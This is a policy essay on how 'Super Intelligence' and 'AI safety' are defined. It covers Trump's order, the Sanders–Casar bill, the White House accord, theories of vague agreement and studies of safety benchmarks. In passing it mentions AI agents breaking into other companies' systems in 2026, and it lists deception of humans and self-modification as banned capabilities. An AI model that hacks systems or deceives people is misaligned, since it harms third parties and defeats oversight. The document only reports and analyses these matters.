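Critics suspect a different motive. Lawler (2026), in *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*, treats the label as part of an effort by Trump and technology executives to shift the narrative about AI. That reading fits the order's promise of "limitless opportunities" and its timing, soon after the break-ins by AI agents. But the word was an odd choice if the aim was to reassure people, because anyone who looks up "superintelligence" will soon find warnings about human extinction. Trump himself said on 4 December that the technology might sometimes be "too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that".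 Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, reports that some experts also consider the term more aspirational than accurate.

### The meaning the word already had

Croxton (2026) wrote in *'Super Intelligence'* that Trump was rebranding AI with "an existing term of art". The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term in a 2014 book, using it for an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every field. Roll Call describes superintelligence, in its usual meaning, as the highest of three levels, with current models at the bottom and a theoretical "artificial general intelligence" that could equal human reasoning in the middle.

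People in the industry still use the word this way. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently warned that superintelligence was coming soon and urged leaders not to allow a "handover" of society to AI. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control of systems a thousand times smarter than they are. His warning makes no sense under the order's definition, by which Super Intelligence arrived decades ago. Yet Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, signed a document that uses the term as Trump does.

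The older meaning matters most to campaigners, because they use it to specify what they want to stop. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could do it safely and controllably. Someone could sign that statement and keep using chatbots and translation software without contradicting it.

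Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, turned the idea into a bill on 23 September 2026, the day after Trump's speech at the UN. Roll Call reports that the bill would ban AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or is capable of destroying humanity. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would then need the department's approval to release a system to the public. In the first week of December, Sanders declared AI a "national emergency" and again asked Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

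There is no direct evidence that Trump took the word to weaken the campaign. He could have known of Sanders and Casar's plan, which they had announced earlier in September, but his stated reasons have nothing to do with the bill. The campaigners have the same difficulty whatever his motive.

### What "ban superintelligence" would cover

Under the order's definition, "Congress should ban superintelligence" is a call to outlaw spam filters, bank fraud checks and the software some hospitals use to predict which patients are about to get worse, which almost nobody supports. Under the older meaning, the ban would apply only to systems that outperform people in all areas, and most people in the field think nobody has built one yet.

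The Sanders–Casar bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to deceive humans, to modify the system's own functions, or to give "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A system could have one of these abilities and still be much less capable than a person at most things. The table applies all three versions to the same five systems.

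| Would the ban cover it? | The order's definition | The older meaning | The Sanders–Casar bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| A spam filter | Yes | No | No |
| Hospital software that predicts which patients will get worse | Yes | No | No |
| A biology model that can help design a pathogen but can't write a letter | Yes | No | Probably, as a precursor |
| A leading chatbot of 2026 | Yes | Probably not | Possibly, if it can deceive people |
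| A system that outperforms the best people in every field | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the last row has the same answer in every column. The third and fourth rows show that the bill doesn't keep to the older meaning either, and an opponent could fairly point out that its ban might cover products already on sale. That would depend largely on how much uplift the officials enforcing the bill decide counts, and whether they treat an inconclusive result, like that of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, as enough.

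The order's definition refers to objectives that people have defined, and doesn't mention the catastrophic-risk camp's main fear about superintelligence, a system that pursues objectives nobody gave it. The definition would probably still cover such a system, because the statute requires only that a system *can* work towards human-defined objectives.

Sanders makes two separate demands, a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. A federal press officer who followed the order would have to write that he wants to pause advanced Super Intelligence and ban superintelligence, which could leave readers wondering why he wants to both pause and ban the same thing. An opponent of the bill could also use the government's official definition to tell voters that Sanders wants to ban Super Intelligence, and point to cancer research that uses it. But Casar has said that the bill would not pause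 all AI systems and that he is excited about medical breakthroughs.

Spelling can help readers tell the two terms apart, since the industry generally writes "superintelligence" and the order writes "Super Intelligence". But the difference can't be heard in speech, and writers don't reliably keep it in print. The summary of Dickey's article for privacy professionals says that agencies must now write "superintelligence", and Roll Call used one word when it quoted Trump's speech.

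Trump also told the UN that "Whoever wins superintelligence wins", a sentence that works with both meanings of the word. Someone who believes that the first country to build a superhuman system will dominate the rest would take it to be about that one invention, while a trade official could take it to mean selling more AI products than China does. Supporters of either goal could applaud the line, even though the two goals call for different policies on matters such as whether to publish model weights.

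### California, Congress and the agencies

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a contrary order the next day. Giella reports that state agencies will keep using the term "artificial intelligence" under the order, "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal government". The order binds only state agencies, but California's transparency laws also use the old term, so a developer may call its technology "AI" in a report to the state and "SI" in a bid for a federal contract.

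Dickey thinks the practical problem for companies is managing two vocabularies that refer to the same systems in some settings but perhaps not in all. Suppose a federal agency asks a supplier to list every SI system it uses. A manager who knows the term from the news might answer "none". But the order's definition would cover the supplier's spam filter and the program that sorts job applications, so the supplier would have unintentionally made a false statement to the government. Wiley Rein adds that federal language may drift away from international standards and companies' own compliance programmes.

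Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, defended the older meaning. On 1 December he guaranteed that from next year Congress would not call artificial intelligence SI unless referring to a frontier language model that was close to, or had reached, "the high bar of super intelligence". Lieu can't guarantee what his colleagues will write, but Congress controls the wording of statutes, and Trump has asked it to adopt his term. Lieu's exception would preserve the distinction that campaigners need, though "close to" leaves room for argument about which models qualify.

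Compliance within the federal government has been fairly good but uneven. The White House was still using "AI" on 8 October, the day that Scribner (2026), in *Trump*, reported that the president had called anyone who says it "the enemy". By December, Giella found officials mostly following the order. The State Department's page on Pax Silica, a programme to strengthen supply chains for AI, calls it the department's "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" but then uses "AI" four times. The Energy Department announced awards to "advance the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science", but six of the 12 projects it listed have "AI" in their names, including AXIS (AI-extended Interfacial Separations).

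None of this has done much harm, because readers can see that both terms refer to the same work. A title that uses "Super Intelligence" without "AI" beside it is more likely to mislead. The administration's Super Intelligence Task Force recently issued guidance on AI compliance, but its name could make readers think it is preparing for machines that surpass humanity.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

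Trump also used the new name for an agreement he signed with six companies on the day of the order. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the other signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which joined the 2023 commitments, did not sign.

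The accord calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy frontier models. First, a company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they pursue the aims their developers intended) during training and use. It looks for risks involving cyber-attacks, biology and chemistry, and makes sure models do not hack other systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. Fourth, an independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three layers and oversees the fixes. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

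These measures are more specific than the term "super intelligence" in the title. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) warned readers of *AISN #83*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, that the term as used in the order refers broadly to AI. Depending on whether readers knew only the older meaning or only the order's, they might have expected a treaty on superhuman machines or rules that covered even spam filters. The controls apply specifically to frontier models, but the four layers include no test for deciding which models those are.

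The four layers also leave the hardest judgement to the companies, because they set no level of risk at which a company must hold a model back. Suppose an auditor finds that a company's monitoring works properly, and the monitoring shows that a new model gives useful advice on nerve agents. The company is supposed to remedy the issues it identifies, but it could add a filter and release the model the same week. The word "unintended" is similarly loose, since it would not cover a break-in that a developer had ordered. The named risks do not include bias, which was on the 2023 list of things to test for.

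Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the accord creates no legal duties, in line with the vice president's stated preference that day for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The accord does mention that turning the measures into laws or regulations may eventually make sense. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, found that people close to the agreement already differed over how much it had settled. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and treated the job as done.

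## When a shared word helps agreement and when it hides disagreement

Dario Amodei signed the accord of September 2026 as a start, and David Sacks treated the same text as the finished job. If its drafters had made them settle which it was first, there might have been no accord. People often can't reach any agreement without a word that each side can interpret in its own way. A legal scholar, a sociologist, a philosopher and several political scientists have defended agreements of this general kind, but much of what they defend is narrower than a shared word.

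### Agreeing on a measure for different reasons

In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994) argues that judges who disagree about liberty, equality and property decide cases together by making incompletely theorized agreements. They agree on the result and on a modest reason for it, without settling the deeper theory. Citizens do the same. One person wants to protect endangered species out of duty to nature, another because ecosystems need them, and a third because an obscure plant might yield a medicine. All three can support the same law without accepting each other's reasons.

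Sunstein's most detailed example is the US Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had to write guidelines for punishing crimes. Some people urged them to rank crimes by how much punishment each deserved, but the members disagreed about the ranking. Others urged them to choose sentences that would deter crime at a reasonable cost, but nobody had evidence linking small differences in sentences to crime rates. The commission gave up on both theories and based its guidelines mainly on the average sentences that judges had imposed.

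Sunstein lists seven advantages of such agreements, including that they suit people with little time and leave room for views to change. The most relevant to AI policy is that the losing side loses less. If judges decide a case on narrow grounds, the losers "lose a decision, but not the world", because the judges haven't rejected their deeper convictions and they may win the next case.

He doesn't claim that agreement makes a decision good. If past sentences reflected prejudice, the commission built that prejudice into its guidelines. He is also writing mainly about courts, where judges have no democratic mandate to impose a grand theory. Legislators can properly argue from first principles, so a minister has less excuse than a judge for avoiding that argument.

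The campaign to publish the White House's framework for testing AI models fits Sunstein's description well. Its supporters disagree about what a good framework would contain, but they are asking for the same document and will know whether it has been published.

### Agreeing on a word for different measures

Sunstein also describes agreements that leave open what to do, which he calls incompletely specified. People may support racial equality but disagree about affirmative action. American legislators have often been able to create large regulatory agencies only by agreeing that rules should be "reasonable" or leave "a margin of safety". People who took no part in the agreement later decide how wide the margin should be.

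Supporters of the endangered species law agree on what the government will do and disagree only about why. Supporters of a safety institute may not have agreed on what it will do. "Safety" in the institute's name works like "a margin of safety", in that people can accept the phrase without agreeing on what it requires. Sunstein's defence of the first kind of agreement is easy to misapply to the second, because people sign both despite their differences.

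That change removes most of the advantages. A camp that loses the dispute over what "safety" means doesn't get the tests it wanted, yet its earlier support still lends authority to the programme. It may also find its cause harder to promote, because the government can reply that it already has a safety institute. Using the shared word also saves little time, because someone still has to choose the tests.

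Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, describes people who disagree on an abstraction and so move to something more particular. Drafters of AI documents often move to something more abstract instead. If they can't agree on which tests a company must pass, they can usually agree that AI should be safe.

Open-ended words are still useful, because some agencies would not exist without them and no legislator can foresee every danger from a new technology. But the case for them is strongest when the people who decide what they mean have to answer for their choice. An American agency that sets a margin of safety normally has to publish a draft rule and respond to comments, and opponents can challenge the rule in court. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart work under much looser arrangements. The British government announced in a press release that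 AISI would not focus on bias, and American officials stopped most of their centre's public reports with a single instruction.

### Stix and Maas's proposal for AI

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied Sunstein's idea to a split in AI policy between researchers who worry about near-term problems, such as biased algorithms, and those who worry about much more capable future systems. The two groups roughly match the fairness camp and the catastrophic-risk camp. Stix and Maas proposed that they cooperate on particular policies without settling their dispute, provided it is unlikely to end soon and the practical problem is urgent.

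They suggest four areas where people focused on AI's present harms and people focused on its distant future might agree. Both groups might want researchers to take more care before publishing work that others could misuse, the first because criminals could exploit it now and the second because openness could be dangerous once systems are far more powerful. Both have already campaigned for limits on military AI. Both have reason to oppose AI-made disinformation, since a society that can't tell what is true will handle any problem badly. Both might also restrict tools for surveillance and manipulation. The first group would object to companies steering their customers' behaviour, while the second would fear that one generation could use such tools to impose its values on all later ones.

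Stix and Maas use three historical examples to argue that a united community has more influence. In the 1950s and 1960s, scientists who opposed defences against ballistic missiles agreed on concrete goals and won over officials, which helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting such defences. Biologists who met at Asilomar in California in 1975 set shared standards for work on recombinant DNA. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, quarrelled in public in 2003 and, in Stix and Maas's view, missed a chance to get politicians to engage with the responsible development of their field. Three cases can't show that unity caused these outcomes. But the two successes involved agreement on something specific, a weapon to oppose or a set of laboratory rules, so they support Sunstein's main kind of agreement better than a shared slogan.

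Stix and Maas acknowledge this risk. They contrast a certification scheme that requires named safety tests with a statement that developers "should ensure responsible AI development". If the groups agreed on the second, they would stop discussing their differences and get no policy in return. By that standard, Stix and Maas's first suggestion needs to be more specific, since "take more care before publishing" could mean a week's delay or a permanent ban.

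They also warn that an agreement that skips the underlying dispute can break down without notice when a new question arises, because nobody has worked out how far it extends. They add that agreement can come too early, because two groups that quickly settle on one policy may never have the longer conversation that would have led both to prefer another.

Some of their forecast has come true. In 2021 they warned that the political mood could shift and that people who saw AI as a race between countries might organise faster. Four years later the American centre had orders to compare American models with China's, and AISI had dropped bias from its agenda. A joint front between the fairness and catastrophic-risk camps might have prevented some of this, but it might also have made all testing look like part of the bias work the Trump administration disliked.

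### The museum that worked without consensus

Another argument for loose concepts comes from research on how scientists work with non-scientists. Star and Griesemer's *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (1989) examines the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley, California, between 1907 and 1939. Its director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted evidence for theories about evolution and the environment. Annie Alexander, the wealthy amateur naturalist who founded the museum, cared little for the theories and wanted to preserve a record of California's wildlife. Amateur collectors enjoyed camping and adding to their collections, and trappers wanted money.

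These people built a successful research museum without agreeing on what it was for. Star and Griesemer conclude that "consensus is not necessary for cooperation". They attribute the success partly to boundary objects, which each group can use in its own way but all of them still recognise as the same thing. California was one. The amateurs' maps of the state showed trails and campsites, and the biologists' maps showed zones of plant and animal life, but both had the same outline.

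"AI safety" looks like a boundary object, since camps with different aims all recognise the term. But Star and Griesemer's explanation of cooperation gave standard methods as much weight as flexible objects. Grinnell gave collectors strict instructions for preserving an animal, labelling it and recording where and when they caught it. The instructions didn't explain the purpose of the work, so a collector who knew nothing of evolution could still supply a specimen that a biologist could use. Twenty years later, in *This is Not a Boundary Object*, Star complained that people who borrowed the concept had concentrated on its flexibility and neglected the arrangements for getting work done.

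The network of national AI institutes comes close to doing both things the museum did. Its members give different reasons for belonging but have agreed on how to run and report a test. They left open whether every test needs an explanation of how the thing it measures could lead to harm. That question is about the purpose of testing, and the museum also made progress by leaving out questions of purpose.

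A shared label is much less useful without a shared way to report results. If one laboratory tests a model for bias and another tests whether it can copy itself, both can file the results under "safety", but neither can use the other's numbers. A shared format that recorded the model's version, its safeguards and the test conditions would help both laboratories, even if they never agreed on which danger was worse.

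### Words that attract a coalition

In 2016 the political scientists Béland and Cox used the term "coalition magnet" for an idea that attracts groups with different interests. The idea must have several possible meanings, and a powerful person or organisation must use it to build support. Their examples are sustainability, social inclusion and solidarity. An environmental group and a manufacturer can both support sustainability, the first to protect forests and the second to secure its supply of timber.

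Words that help build coalitions can outlast the dispute in which they first became useful. In *How framing strategies foster robust policy ideas*, Béland and Cox (2024) trace how solidarity and sustainability began as broad concepts for building coalitions around one large problem and became attractive ways to justify policy proposals. In *Ideas, Coalition Magnets and Policy Change*, Mohun Himmelweit and Lee use the theory of coalition magnets to study why childcare policy expanded differently in Germany, England, South Korea and Japan.

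A word doesn't produce agreement just because it has several meanings. *Policy change and the persuasive potential of polysemic ideas*, by Tubakovic and Cino Pagliarello, shows this with two European Commission slogans. "Europe of Knowledge" helped persuade national governments that working together on education would serve their own interests. "Solidarity" drew attention to asylum seekers arriving at the EU's southern border, but it didn't persuade governments to change how the EU distributes them. Governments distrusted what the Commission meant by the word, and negotiations were adversarial. Tubakovic and Cino Pagliarello conclude that trust and collaborative structures are essential. But cooperating on universities also does a government far less harm with its voters than taking in more asylum seekers, and no choice of word could have changed that.

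Some officials in Washington associated "safety" with censorship in 2025, so "standards and innovation" may have been a better phrase for winning agreement.

The theory explains how a word helps a policy pass, but not whether each supporter gets what it wanted. Béland and Cox's second condition, a powerful sponsor, gives weaker members of a coalition reason to be cautious, because the sponsor who brought everyone together is often well placed to decide what the word will mean once they have signed.

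### A model of the decision to sign

Some simple arithmetic shows why a camp might sign up to an open label and later regret it. This is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose that a policy goes ahead only if every camp signs, and that one camp then gets to fill the label with its own content. That camp gains *v*. Each of the others loses *c*, because money and attention go to a rival's programme. If any camp refuses, there is no policy and everyone gets 0. A camp whose chance of filling the label is *p* can expect:

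expected value = *p* × *v* − (1 − *p*) × *c*

Signing pays if this is above zero, which happens when *p* is greater than *c*/(*v* + *c*).

If *v* is 10 and *c* is 4, the threshold is 4 ÷ 14, or 0.29. Three camps with equal chances each have a 0.33 chance, which is above the threshold, so all three sign, and each expects to gain 0.67. No camp has deceived another, since each knows that the others want something different and thinks the gamble is worth taking.

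Suppose an election cuts one camp's chance to 0.1 and raises its two rivals' to 0.45 each. The unlucky camp's expected value falls to −2.6, while each rival's rises to 2.3. The unlucky camp would cancel the policy if it could. But if the policy will continue anyway, walking out would leave the label to its rivals and guarantee it the full loss of 4, so it does better to stay and argue about the remit. Critics from the fairness camp behaved this way when AISI changed its name. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute complained that AISI's scope had become too narrow, not that the institute existed.

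The number of camps also matters. With four equal camps, each has a chance of 0.25, expects to lose 0.5 and refuses to sign. But if each overestimates its chance at 0.3, each expects to gain 0.2 and they all sign. These estimates can't all be right, because they add up to more than 1. This is false consensus in a strict sense, because the agreement lasts only while the camps don't compare their expectations. A frank conversation about which tests the money would pay for could end it.

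| Situation | Chance of filling the label | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Three equal camps | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| One camp after losing the election | 0.1 | −2.6 |
| Each of its two rivals | 0.45 | 2.3 |
| Four equal camps, true chance | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| Four equal camps, each too optimistic | 0.3 (believed) | 0.2 (believed) |

Most importantly, the calculation leaves out anything that is useful under several meanings of the label. A testing institute buys computers, trains staff, writes software and gains access to unreleased models, all of which can benefit more than one camp. If these are worth *s* to every camp, whichever camp decides what the label means, the threshold falls to (*c* − *s*)/(*v* + *c*). With *s* at 3, it is only 0.07, and even the camp that lost the election expects to gain 0.4. An open label is therefore much easier to justify when most of the money goes into things that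 every camp can use.

The model also assumes that one camp takes everything, though an institute can run several programmes side by side. It leaves out later negotiations, in which a camp that took the whole programme may find that nobody will sign its next proposal. It also misrepresents the light-regulation camp, which may be happiest when nobody gives the label any content, because the government can then point to a promise of safety while companies have no new duties.

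### "Safety cases" and military standards

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety organisations have taken over terms that already had exact meanings in defence engineering, a practice they call "safety revisionism". Defence officials who rely on the original definitions may then approve systems that don't meet them, which is a more serious danger than losing an argument over what a vague word means.

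Khlaaf and Myers West's best example is the safety case. Traditionally, someone first decides how much risk is acceptable for a particular use, and the safety case must then show that the system stays within that limit. The limit can be a number. At the strictest of four standard levels, a safety function may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed, and at the loosest, once in ten. They say Google DeepMind's safety framework reverses this order by using a safety case to set the target. Other proposed safety cases for AI argue that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", but don't define catastrophe or say how unlikely it must be.

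They make a similar complaint about red-teaming. In cybersecurity it means staging a realistic attack to see whether an organisation notices and responds. In AI it usually means probing a model for harmful answers, and a commander can learn little from that about whether the model will work in a war. They contrast this with aviation, where regulators approve a particular design for particular conditions rather than a vehicle in general.

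They argue that the damage occurs when a defence official sees "safety case" or "red-team" in a company's documents and assumes that the company has done the traditional work. Military and civilian standards also influence each other, so a lower standard for an army's targeting software could later become acceptable in policing or energy. Their main American example is Task Force Lima, which the US Defense Department set up to work out how to evaluate general-purpose AI models for military use. It tested capabilities instead of following traditional safety practice, and ended with a new unit being created for rapid experimentation.

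Khlaaf and Myers West show clearly that the vocabulary changed, because they can compare the old and new definitions directly. They have less evidence that this change weakened military standards. They don't identify a standard that anyone formally rewrote to suit the new definitions, and the new unit's methods are mostly unknown. They also blame the belief that America is in an arms race with China. Officials who hold that belief might have hurried AI into service even if the companies had never used the term "safety case".

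Defenders of the newer tests can also say that the tests serve a different purpose. A traditional safety case covers one system in one setting. The developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know all the settings in which people will use it, but can still find out whether the model could help someone make a nerve agent. Khlaaf and Myers West dismiss some of the dangers that motivate such tests as speculative, including models that act against their operators' wishes. That position was easier to defend in 2025, before AI agents broke into other companies' systems in 2026.

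These replies justify running the newer tests, but not treating them as proof that a model is ready for a battlefield. Khlaaf and Myers West accept that systematic safety methods can improve capability tests, but object to using such tests in place of the traditional ones. They are right, because experienced readers know to ask for details when they see a vague word such as "safety", but assume that someone has already supplied them when they see a technical term. Grinnell's specimen labels were useful because readers could safely make that assumption, and his maps would have been worthless if each collector had chosen what "location" meant.

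### Cases on each side

An open label can help two camps and fail a third within a single organisation. AISI's hacking tests serve both the national-security and catastrophic-risk camps, which makes them a good example of Sunstein's main kind of agreement. The fairness camp supported the same institute for a different measure, but lost that measure.

It is also hard to say whether agreeing on a budget counts as agreeing on a measure. The House science committee voted to authorise $20 million a year for the American testing centre, a definite sum that members could support for different reasons. But a budget is only slightly more specific than a name, because the centre's director and the officials above the director still choose how to spend it. Members could check whether the centre received the money, but they did not know which models it would test.

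A shared label need not hide much once legislators write down what it covers, as California's transparency laws show. The state wrote separate laws for training data, catastrophic risk and AI-made images, so anyone who read the bills could see which one to support without first settling what "transparency" means.

The 2026 accord comes closer to hiding disagreement. An observer can check whether a company has the outside auditor and board committee it promised, but the accord sets no level of danger at which a company must hold a model back. Amodei and Sacks could therefore both support it, and their disagreement will matter when an auditor first reports a serious problem.

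### What a survey could measure

People sometimes treat public support for a label as support for a particular programme. A survey experiment could test whether the two match. Researchers would randomly assign respondents to groups, then ask one group whether they support government "safety testing" of AI and ask each of the other groups about only one kind of test, such as whether an AI system gives help with biological weapons, is biased in hiring or has a political slant. The groups are separate because a person who has just endorsed safety testing may feel obliged to endorse every example of it.

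Suppose 80% supported the label and about 75% supported each of the tests. The label would hide little disagreement, and a minister could reasonably treat it as a mandate. If support for the tests ranged from 75% down to 35%, the minister would have a mandate for only some of them. Averages can still mislead, since two tests with 50% support each might appeal to the same half of the public or to opposite halves. Finding out which would require asking a further group about all the tests.

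The Reuters/Ipsos poll on harm from AI and Trump's online vote on names, both from September 2026, were not designed that way, so neither shows which tests the public would support.

An experiment might also find that a specific test is more popular than the label "AI safety". A voter who associates the label with censorship could easily support checking whether a chatbot helps people make a pathogen. If many voters answered that way, politicians could build a larger coalition by naming the test, and the usual reason for leaving the term undefined would no longer apply.

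## How to find out what a label means, and how to fix it in writing

A survey can show which tests the public supports. Asking experts what "safety" means is less reliable because, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out, the definition they endorse may differ from the one they apply. Looking at what people do, such as whom they write papers with and which tests they put under a label, helps detect such differences.

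### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured the divide between AI safety and AI ethics research, two fields that roughly match the catastrophic-risk and fairness camps. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept those that contained at least one of 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", or 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias". They then used a language model to discard papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442. They scored each paper by the share of its safety and ethics terms that were safety terms. Only 9.5% of the papers contained both kinds of term.

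Roytburg and Miller then linked authors who had written papers together, leaving out anyone with only one paper. By their count, 83.1% of collaborations were between researchers in the same group. They also found that chains of five or fewer collaborations connected 16.9% of the pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the group labels at random.

Some of Roytburg and Miller's other evidence for a divide is weaker. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the groups, which they take as a sign that contact depends on a few people. But the figure was still 86.4% with shuffled labels, so it mostly reflects how a few prolific authors connect the whole network. Ethics researchers were also slightly less likely to be within five steps of each other (15.0% of pairs) than of a safety researcher. And 51% of authors with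 at least two papers matched terms from both lists.

Co-authorship shows who works together, which is only indirect evidence of what they mean, since two people may use "safety" identically and never meet. Citation networks would show whether the groups refer to each other's work, but Roytburg and Miller considered citations too noisy. Their sorting also assumed part of the definition of "safety". They told the language model that AI safety was about technical challenges and did not include protection from traditional cyber-attacks, so their results could not reveal a group that used the word to mean such protection.

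### Reading the words in context

In *The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Probasco, Toney and Curlee found 322,209 AI papers from 2010 to 2021 with at least one term that NIST associates with trustworthy AI, about 14% of all AI papers. They then read the titles and abstracts of the 50 most cited papers of 2021 for each term. About half of the "safety" papers used the word in NIST's sense, for AI systems that do not endanger people, property or the environment. The rest used AI to make something else safer, for example by detecting whether workers were wearing safety helmets.

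"Bias" was more misleading. Nearly two-thirds of the 50 papers used it for a technical component of an algorithm, which has nothing to do with unfair treatment. A minister who counted such papers to gauge the amount of research on discrimination could overestimate it threefold. The 50 most cited papers may not be typical, though, and all of them predate ChatGPT.

Toney-Wails, Curlee and Probasco (2024) also found evidence that shared words often have shared meanings. In *Trust Issues*, they compared the research papers with ten policy documents from Australia, Canada, Japan, Britain and the United States, and found broad agreement on what the terms meant. They thought the remaining differences could be overcome. Emphasis differed more than meaning, with accountability one of the most frequent terms in the policy documents but the least used in the research.

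Their finding counts against the idea that every shared word hides a disagreement. But all five countries had endorsed the same OECD recommendation on AI, so some agreement was likely. Some of the differences that Toney-Wails and colleagues consider small also matter in practice. Australia and Japan both support explainability, but Australia's principles list users, creators, lawyers and the public among those who should receive an explanation of an AI system, while Japan's guidance leaves this to be decided case by case. A customer who wants an explanation can therefore cite the text of Australia's principles, but not Japan's guidance.

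Larger comparisons tend to lose this kind of detail. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) hand-coded six international documents, including the EU AI Act, and found 75 concepts, 18 of which appeared in all six. That shows how much vocabulary the documents share, but not whether they require the same things. An MIT project has scored more than 1,000 AI governance documents on how fully they cover 24 kinds of risk. Good coverage requires several sentences on the risk, according to *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026), so a long passage deploring discrimination could score higher than a one-line ban.

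*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) gives each policy separate scores for five aims, such as national security or civil and human rights, so a strong emphasis on one aim isn't hidden in a total. However, it treats "safety and security" as a single aim, so its scores would not show a shift from one to the other.

Researchers at Japan's AI Safety Institute have tried to automate such comparisons. *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani, 2026) compares the British institute's research agenda with nine other documents, including Biden's 2023 order and Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan. Five language models rated the similarity from 0 to 5 on each of 15 activities, such as red-teaming and incident reporting. Three human experts also rated the two American documents. The experts largely agreed with each other,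 but the models' ratings differed from theirs by one to two points on average. A two-point error can turn "largely aligned" into "limited overlap". A zero is also ambiguous, because it is given whenever one of the documents does not mention the activity. The method is good for finding passages that a person should read, but too unreliable for ranking governments.

### Whether "safety" tests measure safety

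Another approach is to examine the tests that researchers call safety tests. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether such tests measure anything beyond general ability. They took 26 chat models and combined each model's results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one ability score. This score, the weighted mix that best captures how the models differ, accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then compared the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety test, with every test scored so that higher meant safer. A correlation of 100% means the rankings were identical, and a negative correlation means more able models tended to do worse on the safety test.

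| Test | Label | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Machine ethics | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Alignment with human preferences | 78.7% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resistance to attack | −31.4% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Bias | −37.3% |
| WMDP, biology | Lack of weapons-relevant knowledge | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety tests closely tracked the models' general ability. A company could therefore train a larger model, see its scores rise and advertise the rise as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. It matters because the same larger model would probably also know more about biological weapons (see the last row of the table).

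A test can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with models' ability. If more capable models give fewer false answers about medicine, patients are better off, and research aimed at that result would count as safety work under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition. Ren and colleagues prefer to reserve "AI safety" for goals that researchers can measure separately from ability. Readers can use their results to identify which tests meet that standard, but not to decide whether the standard is right.

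Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) extended this work in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to see whether tests with the same label rank models in the same order. They dropped eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems. Tests of abilities such as reasoning mostly agreed with each other. But among tests of bias, of refusing harmful requests and of detecting unsafe content, the correlation between two tests with the same label was often close to zero or negative. A shared scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared concept did.

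The bias test BBQ shows how this can happen. It includes questions such as "Maria and John often go to the gym together. Who is strong?" The right answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that models' accuracy on BBQ tracked their results on reasoning tests more closely than their results on other bias tests. BBQ is often the only bias test for which developers report results when they release a new commercial model. Which part of BBQ they report also matters, because Ren and colleagues had found that scores on its unambiguous questions tracked ability (76.8%) but scores on its ambiguous ones did not.

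Weak agreement between two bias tests may mean that one is badly made, or that bias has several parts and each test covers a different one. Desai and colleagues often couldn't tell which, because the people who make benchmarks seldom specify what they intend to measure. *The epistemologies of trust* (2026) argues more broadly that people have failed to define "trustworthy AI" because they hold different worldviews, not because of a technical gap. That argument came from a discussion among institute leaders at one university, so it is more a hypothesis than a measurement. If it is right, drafters will get further by agreeing on what someone must do than by looking for a definition everyone accepts.

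### One clause, three drafts

Drafting can expose many of the same differences in an afternoon. For example, the invented clause "Frontier developers shall undergo independent safety evaluation" leaves open all six questions about system, harm, source, measurement, recipient and consequence, even though it sounds strict.

The clause names companies but not systems, so it could cover a developer's best model, all its products or the models it uses only internally. "Safety" doesn't specify the harm or its source. Under the definition in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, it would exclude terrorists' deliberate use of a model. "Evaluation" could mean an hour of multiple-choice questions or an eight-week laboratory trial. The clause doesn't require anyone to see the result, and a developer would satisfy it even if its model did terribly.

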